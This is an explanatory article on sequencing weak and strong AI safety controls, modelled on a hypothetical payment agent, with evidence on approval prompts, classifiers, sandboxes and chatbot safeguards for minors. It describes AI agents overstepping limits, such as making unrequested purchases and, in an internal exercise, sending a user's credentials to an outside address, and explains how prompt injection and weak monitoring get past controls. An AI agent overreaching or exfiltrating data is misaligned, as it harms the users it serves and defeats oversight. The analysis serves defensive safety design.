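# Choosing between a weaker AI safety control now and a stronger one later

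## What soft, hard and interim controls are

An AI safety control is a measure that reduces the harm an AI system can cause. Companies build controls such as warnings, content filters and limits on what the system may do into their products, and governments impose controls on companies by law. Strong controls usually take longer to prepare than weak ones. A developer can often add a warning in a day, while a software-enforced limit may take months of engineering and a statute may take years. Someone therefore has to decide what happens during the gap period, the time between the decision and the day the stronger control takes effect.

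The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. In practice, decision-makers have more options than acting or waiting, because they can introduce a weak measure and a strong one in different orders, or begin with a measure that is strong but crude.

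A company might offer an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for users with little supervision, and let it make payments. The agent might buy the wrong item, pay a fraudulent seller, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection). The company could tomorrow ship a confirmation prompt that shows the seller and the amount and holds the payment until the user approves it. An enforced spending limit, with the payment system blocking any payment above a set amount, would take 12 weeks.

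The company is hypothetical, but real companies have faced much the same choice. At launch, the payments company Stripe required consumers to approve every purchase an agent made. In an April 2026 statement quoted on the software-design wiki sysdesign-wiki, Stripe said it planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents can act without further approval. Coinbase launched wallets for AI agents in February 2026. These enforce limits per session and per transaction, according to Spark's *AI Agent Payment Authorization*.

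### Telling soft from hard

A soft control discourages or reveals harm, but people can ignore or override it. A hard control prevents the harmful action or binds whoever would carry it out. The two differ in whether they stop the act or only discourage it, who can override them, and what happens after a breach.

Hospital software uses the terms "soft-stop" and "hard-stop" for the same distinction. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe a soft-stop as an alert that usually requires only an acknowledgement before the clinician's order goes ahead. A hard-stop blocks a potentially dangerous order, though some hard-stops let the clinician continue after a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist. Both kinds can therefore allow an override, and much depends on whether it requires a second person. Clinicians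 often use overrides that are easy. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a finding that they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts had little clinical relevance, so much of the overriding may have been sensible.

By the same override test, a spending limit can be soft or hard depending on where it is enforced. A developer could write the limit into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Spark calls such a rule a suggestion because prompt injection can bypass it, whereas a limit in the wallet system holds whatever the model does. ACI Worldwide, a payments vendor, describes a similar control, a payment token that works only for a particular merchant, amount or time window. *Hierarchy of Controls*, workplace safety guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control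 and Prevention, uses a matching criterion, noting that the most effective engineering controls prevent users from modifying them and need minimal user action.

No control is hard against everyone. The company that builds the spending limit can raise or remove it, so the limit binds the agent, its users and any attacker, but not the company. A statute can bind the company by penalizing a breach, even though it doesn't physically prevent one, which is why the tests include the question about consequences. A voluntary pledge may have the same wording as a statute, but it is soft because a company can drop it without a legal penalty.

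Eight common AI controls come out as follows.

| Control | Does it stop the act? | Who can override it? | What follows a breach? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | No | Any user who ignores it | Possible loss of the account, if the provider notices | Soft |
| Warning | No | Any user | Usually nothing | Soft |
| Confirmation prompt | Only if the user declines | The user, with one click | Usually nothing | Soft |
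| Monitoring | Only if someone steps in before the act is complete | Anyone who escapes detection | Review, suspension or shutdown | Soft, or mixed if it triggers an automatic stop |
| Classifier that blocks | Yes, for what it recognises | Users who find a way past it | A blocked response, sometimes the end of the session | Mixed |
| Permission limit | Yes | The administrator who sets it | The system rejects the action | Hard |
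| Restricted access | Yes, for people without access | The provider | Loss of access for users who break its terms | Hard |
| Statute | Not physically | The legislature that can amend it | Legal penalties | Hard, if authorities enforce it |

The confirmation prompt is a softer control than it looks. The payment does wait for a click, but clicking takes almost no effort, and the person clicking usually wants the task finished. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention, and notes that users could also switch off every prompt with a single setting. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands were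 probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

In a more direct test by the company, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures deserve some caution because they are second-hand and Anthropic used the test's results to justify moving away from prompts. They do fit a warning from Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision may provide only the appearance of oversight. Manheim and Homewood think human approval can work, but only where designers build the system around real judgment and can show that it works.

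Anthropic's alternative is a mixed control. In auto mode, the AI makes the permission decisions itself while automated safeguards check actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the research preview to 24 March and general availability to 10 July. In August the company made auto mode the default on several plans. In the test Hyrax reports, the automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), so it acted as a hard control for those commands but did not stop the other 116.

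Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, class monitoring as a means of detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction, and its value depends on whether an alert leads to a timely intervention. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that people or software be able to detect and intervene faster than the AI system completes any safety-relevant action. If a reviewer sees an alert an hour after an agent's payment has settled, monitoring has revealed the harm but not prevented it, whereas an alert that freezes the payment before it settles makes monitoring part of a hard control.

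A legal requirement can be implemented through soft controls. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, found that hospital administrators carried out the state's legal limits through prompts and alerts in the medical record software. Some alerts only gave information or asked the prescriber to tick a box about compliance. The study also uses "hard-stop" for any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on. By the tests above, such an alert may be only a confirmation prompt, so a control's label is a poor guide to its class.

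A hard control can still be unsafe. The review of computerized alerts mentions a near-hard-stop that caused clinically important delays to patients' treatment. The company's spending limit would allow any number of payments to a fraudulent seller, as long as each was under the limit. Such gaps are hard to avoid because, as Manheim and Homewood explain, the designers of a limit that works without human oversight have to formalise all the situations in which it must apply. Engineers do this routinely for a fuel injector pump, but an agent that can shop anywhere on the internet meets far more situations. This is one reason hard controls take longer to build.

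### What "interim" adds

An interim control is used until a planned stronger control is ready. The word "interim" refers to how long the control is meant to last, and the control itself can be weak or strong. The term is common in workplace safety. *Hazard Prevention and Control*, guidance from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), tells employers to use interim controls while they develop longer-term solutions. *Interim Measures*, from the private training firm OSHAcademy, gives examples ranging from taping down loose wires, which is a weak measure, to temporarily shutting down an operation, which is about as hard as a control can be.

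The payment company could also choose a soft or a hard interim control. A confirmation prompt would be soft, and switching payments off for 12 weeks would be hard. Soft controls can also be permanent, as most usage policies are. The prompt would be interim only if the company planned to follow it with a limit.

### The ranking in safety engineering

Safety engineers rank ways of reducing risk by how dependable they are. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, lists three steps: remove the hazard through inherently safe design, guard against the risks that remain, and inform users about any that are still left. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a protective feature built into the product is likely to stay effective, but a guard can fail or people can defeat it, and people may not follow the information they are given. An agent with no ability to pay would be the safe design,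 the spending limit is a guard, and a notice that the agent makes mistakes is information. The confirmation prompt is similar to the notice, because it protects only users who read it.

The CDC uses a longer version for workplaces: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls such as training, and personal protective equipment. The first three rank higher because they work without much human interaction. The EU's AI Act also includes the three-step order. *Article 9* requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then apply control measures to risks they cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training.

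The ranking fits AI less neatly than it fits machinery. Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI measures by the level at which they act: training data, the model, the surrounding system, and the wider ecosystem of users and institutions. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resembles inherently safe design. Early evidence suggests that filtering can robustly keep a model from learning complex scientific topics but fail to remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. "Unlearning", which tries to remove a capability after training, works in most situations, but adversarial users can restore the capability. A measure near the top of the ranking may therefore be less durable than a guard ranked below it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that developers currently rely more on post-deployment measures, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

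Catalogues of AI controls don't help much in judging how strong a control is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted them into governance, technical, operational and transparency controls. These categories describe what a measure does, and each category can include both soft and hard controls.

The ranking shows employers which control to aim for, but not what to do until it is ready. The CDC advises employers to work through its list from the top, but it also requires them to supply protective equipment, the lowest level, while other controls are under development.

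### Four sequences

Developers seldom rely on one control. The Frontier Model Forum describes layered safeguards, in which a developer combines several measures so that if one fails, another limits the damage. It also describes staged release. A developer first gives a new model to a small group under strict monitoring, then perhaps to verified commercial customers, then to researchers, and eventually to the public, and uses what it learns at each stage to plan the next. Staged release limits how many people can use the system before its controls have been shown to work.

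When a soft control is ready now and a hard one is not, there are four basic sequences:

- Soft first: the company ships the confirmation prompt tomorrow and replaces it with the spending limit after 12 weeks. A government does the same when it accepts voluntary pledges while it drafts a statute.
- Unprotected wait: the agent goes on making payments for 12 weeks with no new control, and then the limit arrives.
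- Withholding: nobody can use the payment feature until the limit is ready. If the feature is already live, the company switches it off.
- Restrict first: the company imposes a blunt hard limit at once, for example by allowing payments to only a few approved sellers, and relaxes it as evidence or better safeguards arrive.

Withholding and restricting first both start with a hard control, but they differ in what the company can learn. If it switches payments off, it sees no real transactions, whereas if it allows a few approved sellers, it sees some, though perhaps not the kind that would cause trouble later. Staged release is a form of restricting first, since it excludes most people at the start and gradually lets them in.

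These sequences describe the order in which controls take effect, not necessarily the order in which engineers build them. The company can start work on the spending limit on or before the day it ships the prompt. It can also keep the prompt after the limit takes effect. The prompt gives a user the chance to catch a small payment to the wrong seller, which the limit would let through, and the limit stops a large payment that a tired user has approved.

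Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, can support both soft and hard controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says that the protocol creates signed records of what the user authorized, including a price limit, and that a purchase can go ahead either when the user expressly approves it or when the agent executes it itself. According to the protocol's documentation, the user's constraints are set before the agent chooses a particular purchase. A signed record can prove afterwards what the user authorized, but it prevents an unauthorized payment only if the merchant or the payment provider checks it before the money moves.

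## Calculating the harm during the gap

The simplified model below, made for this reference, compares three of the four sequences: soft first, an unprotected wait and withholding. It assumes that harm builds up at a steady weekly rate and that each control prevents a fixed share of it, though neither assumption is exactly true in practice. It leaves out restricting first, whose value depends partly on what the company learns from a limited release.

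| Symbol | Meaning | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| h | Weekly harm with no control | 10 |
| s | Share of harm that the soft control prevents | 0.3 |
| k | Share of harm that the hard control prevents | 0.9 |
| T | Weeks until the hard control is ready | 12 |
| d | Weeks of delay that building the soft control adds | 2 |
| H | Horizon, the number of weeks over which the company counts harm | 104 |
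| p | Added chance that the hard control never arrives because the soft one came first | Varies |
| b | Weekly benefit lost if the company withholds the feature | Varies |

The values for the payment agent are assumptions. A unit of harm could be $1,000 of users' losses, so h = 10 means $10,000 a week. The delay d arises because the same engineers may have to build both controls.

### Soft first against an unprotected wait

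In an unprotected wait, users bear the full harm for T weeks. The hard control then leaves a share of 1 − k for the rest of the horizon, so the total is:

hT + h(1 − k)(H − T)

If the company ships the soft control first and the hard one follows, the soft control is in force for T + d weeks. The total becomes:

h(1 − s)(T + d) + h(1 − k)(H − T − d)

There is also a chance p that the hard control never arrives. In that case the soft control stays for the whole horizon, and each week after T + d has h(k − s) more harm than it would have had. The expected harm of soft first is therefore:

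h(1 − s)(T + d) + h(1 − k)(H − T − d) + p × h(k − s)(H − T − d)

Subtracting this from the harm of the unprotected wait cancels most of the terms. Soft first does better when:

sT > (k − s)[d + p(H − T − d)]

The left side is the protection users gain during the original gap. The right side is the protection they lose by having the weaker control when they could have had the stronger one. That loss lasts at least d weeks and, with probability p, for the rest of the horizon. The weekly harm h cancels out, so the company can choose between these two sequences without knowing how dangerous the agent is.

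For the payment agent, sT is 3.6 and k − s is 0.6, so the part in square brackets must stay below 6. If p = 0, soft first causes less harm as long as building the prompt delays the spending limit by less than 6 weeks. If the delay is 2 weeks, the condition becomes 2 + 90p < 6, and soft first causes more harm once p exceeds about 4.4%.

Over two years, waiting without protection causes 212 units of harm. Soft first causes 188 if the limit arrives and 728 if it doesn't. It therefore saves 24 units over waiting if the limit arrives, but losing the limit adds 540. The prompt reduces harm for only 12 weeks, while the harm from losing the limit lasts 90. Soft first causes less expected harm than waiting only if the chance of losing the limit is below about 4.4% (24/540).

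A longer horizon makes the company less tolerant of this risk. The break-even value of p is about 10.5% over one year and 1.6% over five. A longer gap raises it. If the limit takes 24 weeks instead of 12, soft first breaks even over two years at a p of almost 13%. This matters because T is only a forecast, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that safety measures vary widely in the time and resources they need.

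Since p is an added chance, it excludes any risk that the company would have abandoned the limit anyway. That background risk favours soft first, because the prompt still gives some protection if the limit never arrives. If there is a 10% chance that the limit never arrives under either sequence, the break-even value of p rises from 4.4% to about 9.8%. The model takes p as an input, and estimating it would require evidence of how often a weak control displaces a strong one.

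### Adding the option of withholding

Withholding causes no harm during the gap, but users and the company lose the benefit b every week. Its total cost is bT + h(1 − k)(H − T). With p = 0, withholding beats soft first when:

bT < h(1 − s)T + h(k − s)d

The right side is the harm that gets past the prompt in the first 12 weeks plus the added harm from the limit arriving late. With h = 10 and d = 2, it is 84 + 12 = 96, so withholding the agent is better if its weekly benefit is below 8 units. Because h no longer cancels, the company needs an estimate of how dangerous the agent is.

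If the feature is worth between 8 and 10 units, soft first is the best of the three options, though withholding is still better than an unprotected wait. Above 10 units, the feature is worth more than the harm it causes even with no control. A positive p strengthens the case for withholding, and at p = 4.4% the cutoff for withholding rises from 8 to 10 units.

Adding b and h together hides who bears each. Much of b may be the company's revenue, while h falls on users. The sum also ignores the time people spend answering prompts, which slightly lowers the benefit of soft first.

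Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar tradeoff. It explains that the company judged the possible damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high to ship it in April 2026. But it also argues that more is lost by not deploying as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, which means that b is rising too.

### How much prompts and warnings prevent

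The result depends heavily on s, and measurements of s differ by a factor of more than ten. The test closest to the payment agent is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They refused the two purchases 45 times out of 68, or 66%.

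The coding testers in Anthropic's study did much worse, catching 13.6% of dangerous commands. A research vendor had replaced one permission prompt in each session with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions, faced at most 18 prompts and finished in about 11 minutes on average, while the coding testers were in the middle of technical work. Neither group had its own money or files at stake, and real losses might make people more careful. Overreach is also not necessarily harmful, since some of Yan's participants may have wanted the insurance.

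Putting these figures into the model shows how much depends on them. The table keeps the other values for the payment agent.

| Source of the value for s | s | Soft first wins at p = 0 if d is below | With d = 2, soft first wins if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 5 days | It loses at any p |
| Coding testers overall | 0.136 | 2.1 weeks | 0.15% |
| Assumed value | 0.3 | 6 weeks | 4.4% |
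| Unrequested purchases, with approval of every action | 0.66 | 33 weeks | 34% |

The effect of an approval prompt also depends on how many the reviewer has already seen. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests from a coding agent with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine approval. The tired reviewer may approve a malicious action that the other would catch, so asking more often can make a system less safe. The payment company might therefore protect users better by asking only about new sellers or large amounts. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Such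 fatigue could set in during a 12-week gap, since Anthropic saw it within weeks of launching Claude Code.

Some users never see the prompt. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If those sessions were otherwise like the rest, a 13.6% catch rate would prevent only about 10% of the dangerous commands overall. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of failures and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the user's files. These reports can't give a value for s, however, because they leave out cases where a prompt worked.

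Approval rates, such as the 97% for Claude Code prompts, don't show what share of dangerous commands users catch. If 3 in 100 commands were dangerous, users who approve 97% might be rejecting all of the dangerous ones or none of them. A comparison within the product is more informative. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people exercise judgment when a request describes something they can assess, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

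Warnings without any approval step may do less still. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably change how far people believed they were in the right or whether they intended to repair the relationship. Some confidence intervals leave room for a small benefit. The experiment measured opinions and intentions, so it does not provide a value of s for payments.

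### How much enforced limits prevent

Good measurements of k are even harder to find. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code, enforced by the operating system, that stops the agent from changing files outside its working folder and allows it to connect only to approved servers. In internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure counts interruptions, although people often cite it as a safety result. Fewer prompts may indirectly improve safety by leaving users more alert to those that remain, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

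The value of k also depends on who sets the limit and how. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a sandbox protects users only if someone has configured it correctly. Anthropic gives an example from another of its products, Claude Cowork, whose sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product could not work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, even though the sandbox was working as specified.

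In Yan's experiment, one group of users set their own limits by choosing a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. The software always enforced "never", but participants chose it for only 16 of 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114. As a result, the rules blocked only 31 of 245 unrequested actions, about 13%, and participants' refusals at runtime brought the total to about 40%. If the payment company lets users choose their spending limits, it can't assume a k of 0.9.

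Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the commands planted in the coding study. It blocked 800 that the humans approved, while the humans blocked only 6 that it missed. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, assuming the reviewers were as tired as those in the study. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 83% of actions that Claude had really attempted in employees' sessions. That figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%.

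These are catch rates on chosen examples, whereas k is a share of all harm. The two are equal only if the examples resemble what goes wrong in practice and the missed actions are no worse than the caught ones. A better measurement compares the same system with and without the control. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to make this comparison using prompt injection attacks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with no safeguard and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated review, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review. Against Anthropic's own models, the rate fell from 0.09% to zero, which is weak evidence of how well the safeguard works because so few attacks succeeded without it.

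Data from real use provide a weaker comparison. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users mostly chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. Both groups also had some control in place, so the figures don't measure how much harm either control prevents compared with having no control.

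For rules that governments impose on companies, the available numbers are opinions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Those percentages measure agreement among experts, so they can't be used as s or k in the model. The experts were also told to assume that the measures would be legally required and well executed, which is close to assuming that a control is hard. Even for technical safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum says that developers have only begun to explore structured ways of turning test results into estimates of residual risk.

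### When users trust the weak control too much

The model has so far assumed that people behave the same way with or without the prompt. If they believe that the prompt protects them, they may let the agent shop on unfamiliar sites or stop checking their bank statements. Suppose this raises their exposure to harm by a fraction r. The prompt then leaves a share of (1 + r)(1 − s) of the original harm, and its effective value falls to:

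1 − (1 + r)(1 − s)

With s = 0.3, a 20% rise in exposure reduces the effective value to 0.16. Soft first can then tolerate a delay of at most 2.6 weeks, or a p of at most about 0.7% when the delay is 2 weeks. A rise of about 43% cancels the prompt's protection. Some of the extra use may be good, because people who feel safe also buy things they want, and a full comparison would include that benefit.

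Nobody appears to have measured r for AI agents, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Yan's experiment, participants reported feeling similarly high control in all three designs, even though those who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve every action. When asked about an unrequested action, the rule-writers approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for those asked about every action. Having written a rule may have made them feel protected, but the designs differed in several ways, and the rule-writers saw only the actions they had set to "ask".

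Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, which looks like growing trust. Anthropic reports that they also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so they may have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped supervising it.

Warnings might cause the same problem by making a system seem honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes respondents who trusted a system more because they took its AI disclaimer as a sign that it knew its limits. The study had 52 participants and relied on their own ratings. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the measure probably did not capture much. In the larger experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, explicit warnings lowered trust. Their concern about a "false sense of protection" applies at least as much to the regulators and companies that rely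 on labels as to the people who read them.

### Harm that grows over time

Weekly harm may rise during the gap as more people use the agent or it becomes more capable. Delaying or losing the hard control then does more harm, because the later weeks are more harmful. If the payment agent's weekly harm doubles every 26 weeks, the longest delay at which soft first still breaks even falls from 6 weeks to 4.8. With a 2-week delay, the break-even value of p falls from 4.4% to about 0.8%.

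The comparison with withholding the feature depends on why harm grows. If the benefit stayed constant, the same growth would raise the cutoff for b from 8 to about 9.7. But if harm grows because more people use the feature, the benefit lost by withholding it probably grows too, and the cutoff may hardly change.

Harm does not necessarily grow with capability. Anthropic says that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while wider access has increased the damage a failure could do. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. h rises if the possible damage grows faster than the likelihood of failure falls.

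The shares s and k can change too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability-control gap" that widens when what AI systems can do grows faster than people's capacity to monitor and interrupt them. They add that neither quantity has an agreed scale and that a widening gap does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate. The payment company risks measuring k on today's agent and applying it next year to an agent that finds ways around the limit.

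### When one rare disaster dominates the average

An average of 10 units of losses a week can come from different risks. The payment agent might cause 10 units of small losses every week. Or it might cause 2 units of small losses a week and have a 1-in-1,000 chance each week of a disaster that causes 8,000 units of losses. In the second case, the disaster accounts for 80% of the average, but the chance that it happens during a 12-week gap is only about 1.2%. The company would most likely see only small losses during the gap, and the prompt would seem to work.

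Suppose the prompt stops 30% of the small losses and does nothing against the disaster. Its overall s is then 0.06 instead of 0.3. If the limit still prevents 90% of both kinds of harm, soft first wins only if the prompt delays the limit by less than 6 days, even with p = 0. But the findings of Salerno and colleagues suggest that people may look harder at a very large payment than at a small one, in which case the prompt would do better against the disaster than against small losses.

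Tests on ordinary mistakes may not show which case applies. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine instructions. In 24 of 25 attempts, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Safeguards that compare an action with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect, because the user had supplied the instructions. A confirmation prompt would have relied on the same deceived person. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

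The model also adds up weekly harms as though good weeks could make up for bad ones. That is reasonable for refundable payments but not for permanent losses. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between a severe disaster that society can recover from and one that destroys the means of recovery. When a permanent loss is possible, decision-makers should separately consider the chance of it happening during the gap under each sequence. Low expected harm may not justify releasing a feature protected only by a prompt.

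## Releasing the weaker control first

The case for releasing the weaker control first has four premises: the system is harming people now, the weaker control would prevent some of that harm, using it would teach its makers how to build the stronger one, and building the weaker control would not delay the stronger one by much. If all four are true, releasing the weaker control first is better than leaving the system in use without a control until the stronger one is ready. They do not show that it is better than keeping the system off the market until then, which also avoids the harm.

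### Testing the premises

Current harm is a reason to ship a weaker control quickly only if people are already using the product. If the payment company hasn't launched its agent, no users are losing money that a confirmation prompt could save. The company would have to argue instead that the agent's benefits outweigh the harm the prompt fails to prevent, and it isn't a neutral judge of that because it earns revenue from the launch.

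Other risks lie mostly in the future. An AI system that could design its own successor without human help might be very dangerous, but no such system exists yet. A weak control on that risk would prevent little or no harm today, so the case for releasing it early depends on what people would learn by using it.

It is uncertain whether a weak control prevents much harm, because the earlier results for prompts and warnings varied widely. A company can test its own control fairly cheaply by releasing it to a random half of its users for the first few weeks and comparing the losses in the two groups.

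Learning is a reason to release the weaker control first only if the company could not get the same information another way. If the payment agent ran for 12 weeks with no new control, the company would still see complaints, refunds and fraud reports. A prompt asking users to approve payments would also record which payments they refuse, which could help the company set the spending limit. That record is less useful if tired users approve almost everything.

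Learning even a little from the weaker control can be valuable, because the strong control stays in force much longer than the gap lasts. In the earlier calculation, the prompt prevented 24 units of harm over two years. If the record of refusals helped engineers build a limit that stopped 92% of harm instead of 90%, the improvement would prevent another 18 units.

Whether the weak control delays the strong one depends largely on who builds each. A product team can add a reminder to a chatbot without taking engineers away from training a classifier. At the payment company, the same engineers would have to build both controls.

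### Karnofsky's case for early release

The best-known argument for imperfect early controls concerns companies' risk practices rather than product features. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes that AI companies develop these practices the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing its problems and revising it. His main example is the "if-then commitment", a company's promise to put certain safeguards in place if its models reach a certain dangerous capability. He compares the early versions to a minimum viable product, the simplest version that a company can put into use and improve.

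Karnofsky starts with how other industries manage risk. US nuclear regulators estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators generally require studies that measure a drug's effects on health indicators chosen beforehand. The possible harms from AI are much broader and vaguer, and many involve systems that nobody has built.

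He uses chemical and biological weapons as an example. To manage the risk rigorously, a company would need to know which steps of weapons production AI can help with, which actors it would help and by how much. It would also need to know how to stop those actors from getting the help or stealing the model. It may not be possible to answer these questions well until systems exist that clearly pose the risk, and by then the risk may be large.

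Karnofsky thinks research alone could take decades to produce mature risk management practices. In his view, the possibility of such a long wait makes two opposite proposals less attractive and less realistic. One is to delay AI development until risk management can give high assurance. The other is to delay regulation until the field matures, while development continues freely.

One objection is that provisional rules escape scrutiny. A company can hardly break a vague commitment, and outsiders cannot check reasoning it has not published. Because everyone expects the rules to change, the company can also drop an inconvenient one and describe the change as learning. Karnofsky partly agrees. He expects early practices to be poorly explained and justified, and he warns against confusing them with risk management in mature industries. He replies that critics would do better to ask how often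 a company revises its framework and whether it lists its key open questions and eventually resolves them.

Those questions are useful because outsiders can answer them, but the answers don't show whether a revision strengthens or weakens a rule. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a case from May 2025. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define the fourth level by the time the company reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, its policy gave general capability thresholds for the fourth level but left out the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company had originally promised.

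A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history did not explicitly mention that Anthropic had removed the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic had revised its framework, as Karnofsky recommends, and weakened one commitment in the process. Critics could only find this out by comparing versions. His reply would be more convincing if companies also had to announce whenever they weakened a commitment and explain why.

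A software company learns quickly from a bad release because users complain and the damage is usually repairable. Rare disasters seldom give such feedback, which further limits the comparison with products. Releasing a control early and improving it therefore suits frequent, visible harms better, even though Karnofsky proposes this approach partly with rare disasters in mind.

### Chatbots and minors

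Chatbots for teenagers are a test of releasing the weaker control first when harm is already happening. In 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI (whose users talk to AI characters) all faced accusations that their chatbots had harmed minors. Each company introduced interim controls and followed them with stronger ones.

| Company | Interim control | Stronger control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Break reminders, 4 August 2025; parental controls, 29 September 2025 | Age prediction, from 20 January 2026 | 24 weeks from the first reminders |
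| Meta | Temporary training changes, 29 August 2025 | Suspension of AI characters for teenagers, announced 23 January 2026 | At least 21 weeks |
| Character.AI | Daily time limit, announced 29 October 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | 27 days |

Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Two weeks later, the company said it would train its AI not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to send them to expert resources instead. It would also avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations and limit teenagers to a selection of its AI characters. Meta described these steps as temporary while it worked on longer-term measures. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, objected that companies should test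 products for safety before releasing them, not after harm has occurred.

In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, starting early in 2026. In January it switched from releasing the weaker control first to withholding the characters, saying it would suspend all teenagers' access to them until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

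Character.AI enforced its interim control through software, which at first limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day. The company planned to keep lowering the limit until the ban took effect. The limit reduced how long teenagers talked to the characters but did not make the conversations safer. It applied only to users whom the company knew or judged to be minors.

Character.AI acted more slowly than the four-week gap suggests. It had announced softer measures in December 2024, nearly a year before the ban, including a separate, more cautious model for teenagers and a notice to users who had spent an hour on the service. When the company explained the ban, it cited questions from regulators and others about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if content filters worked perfectly.

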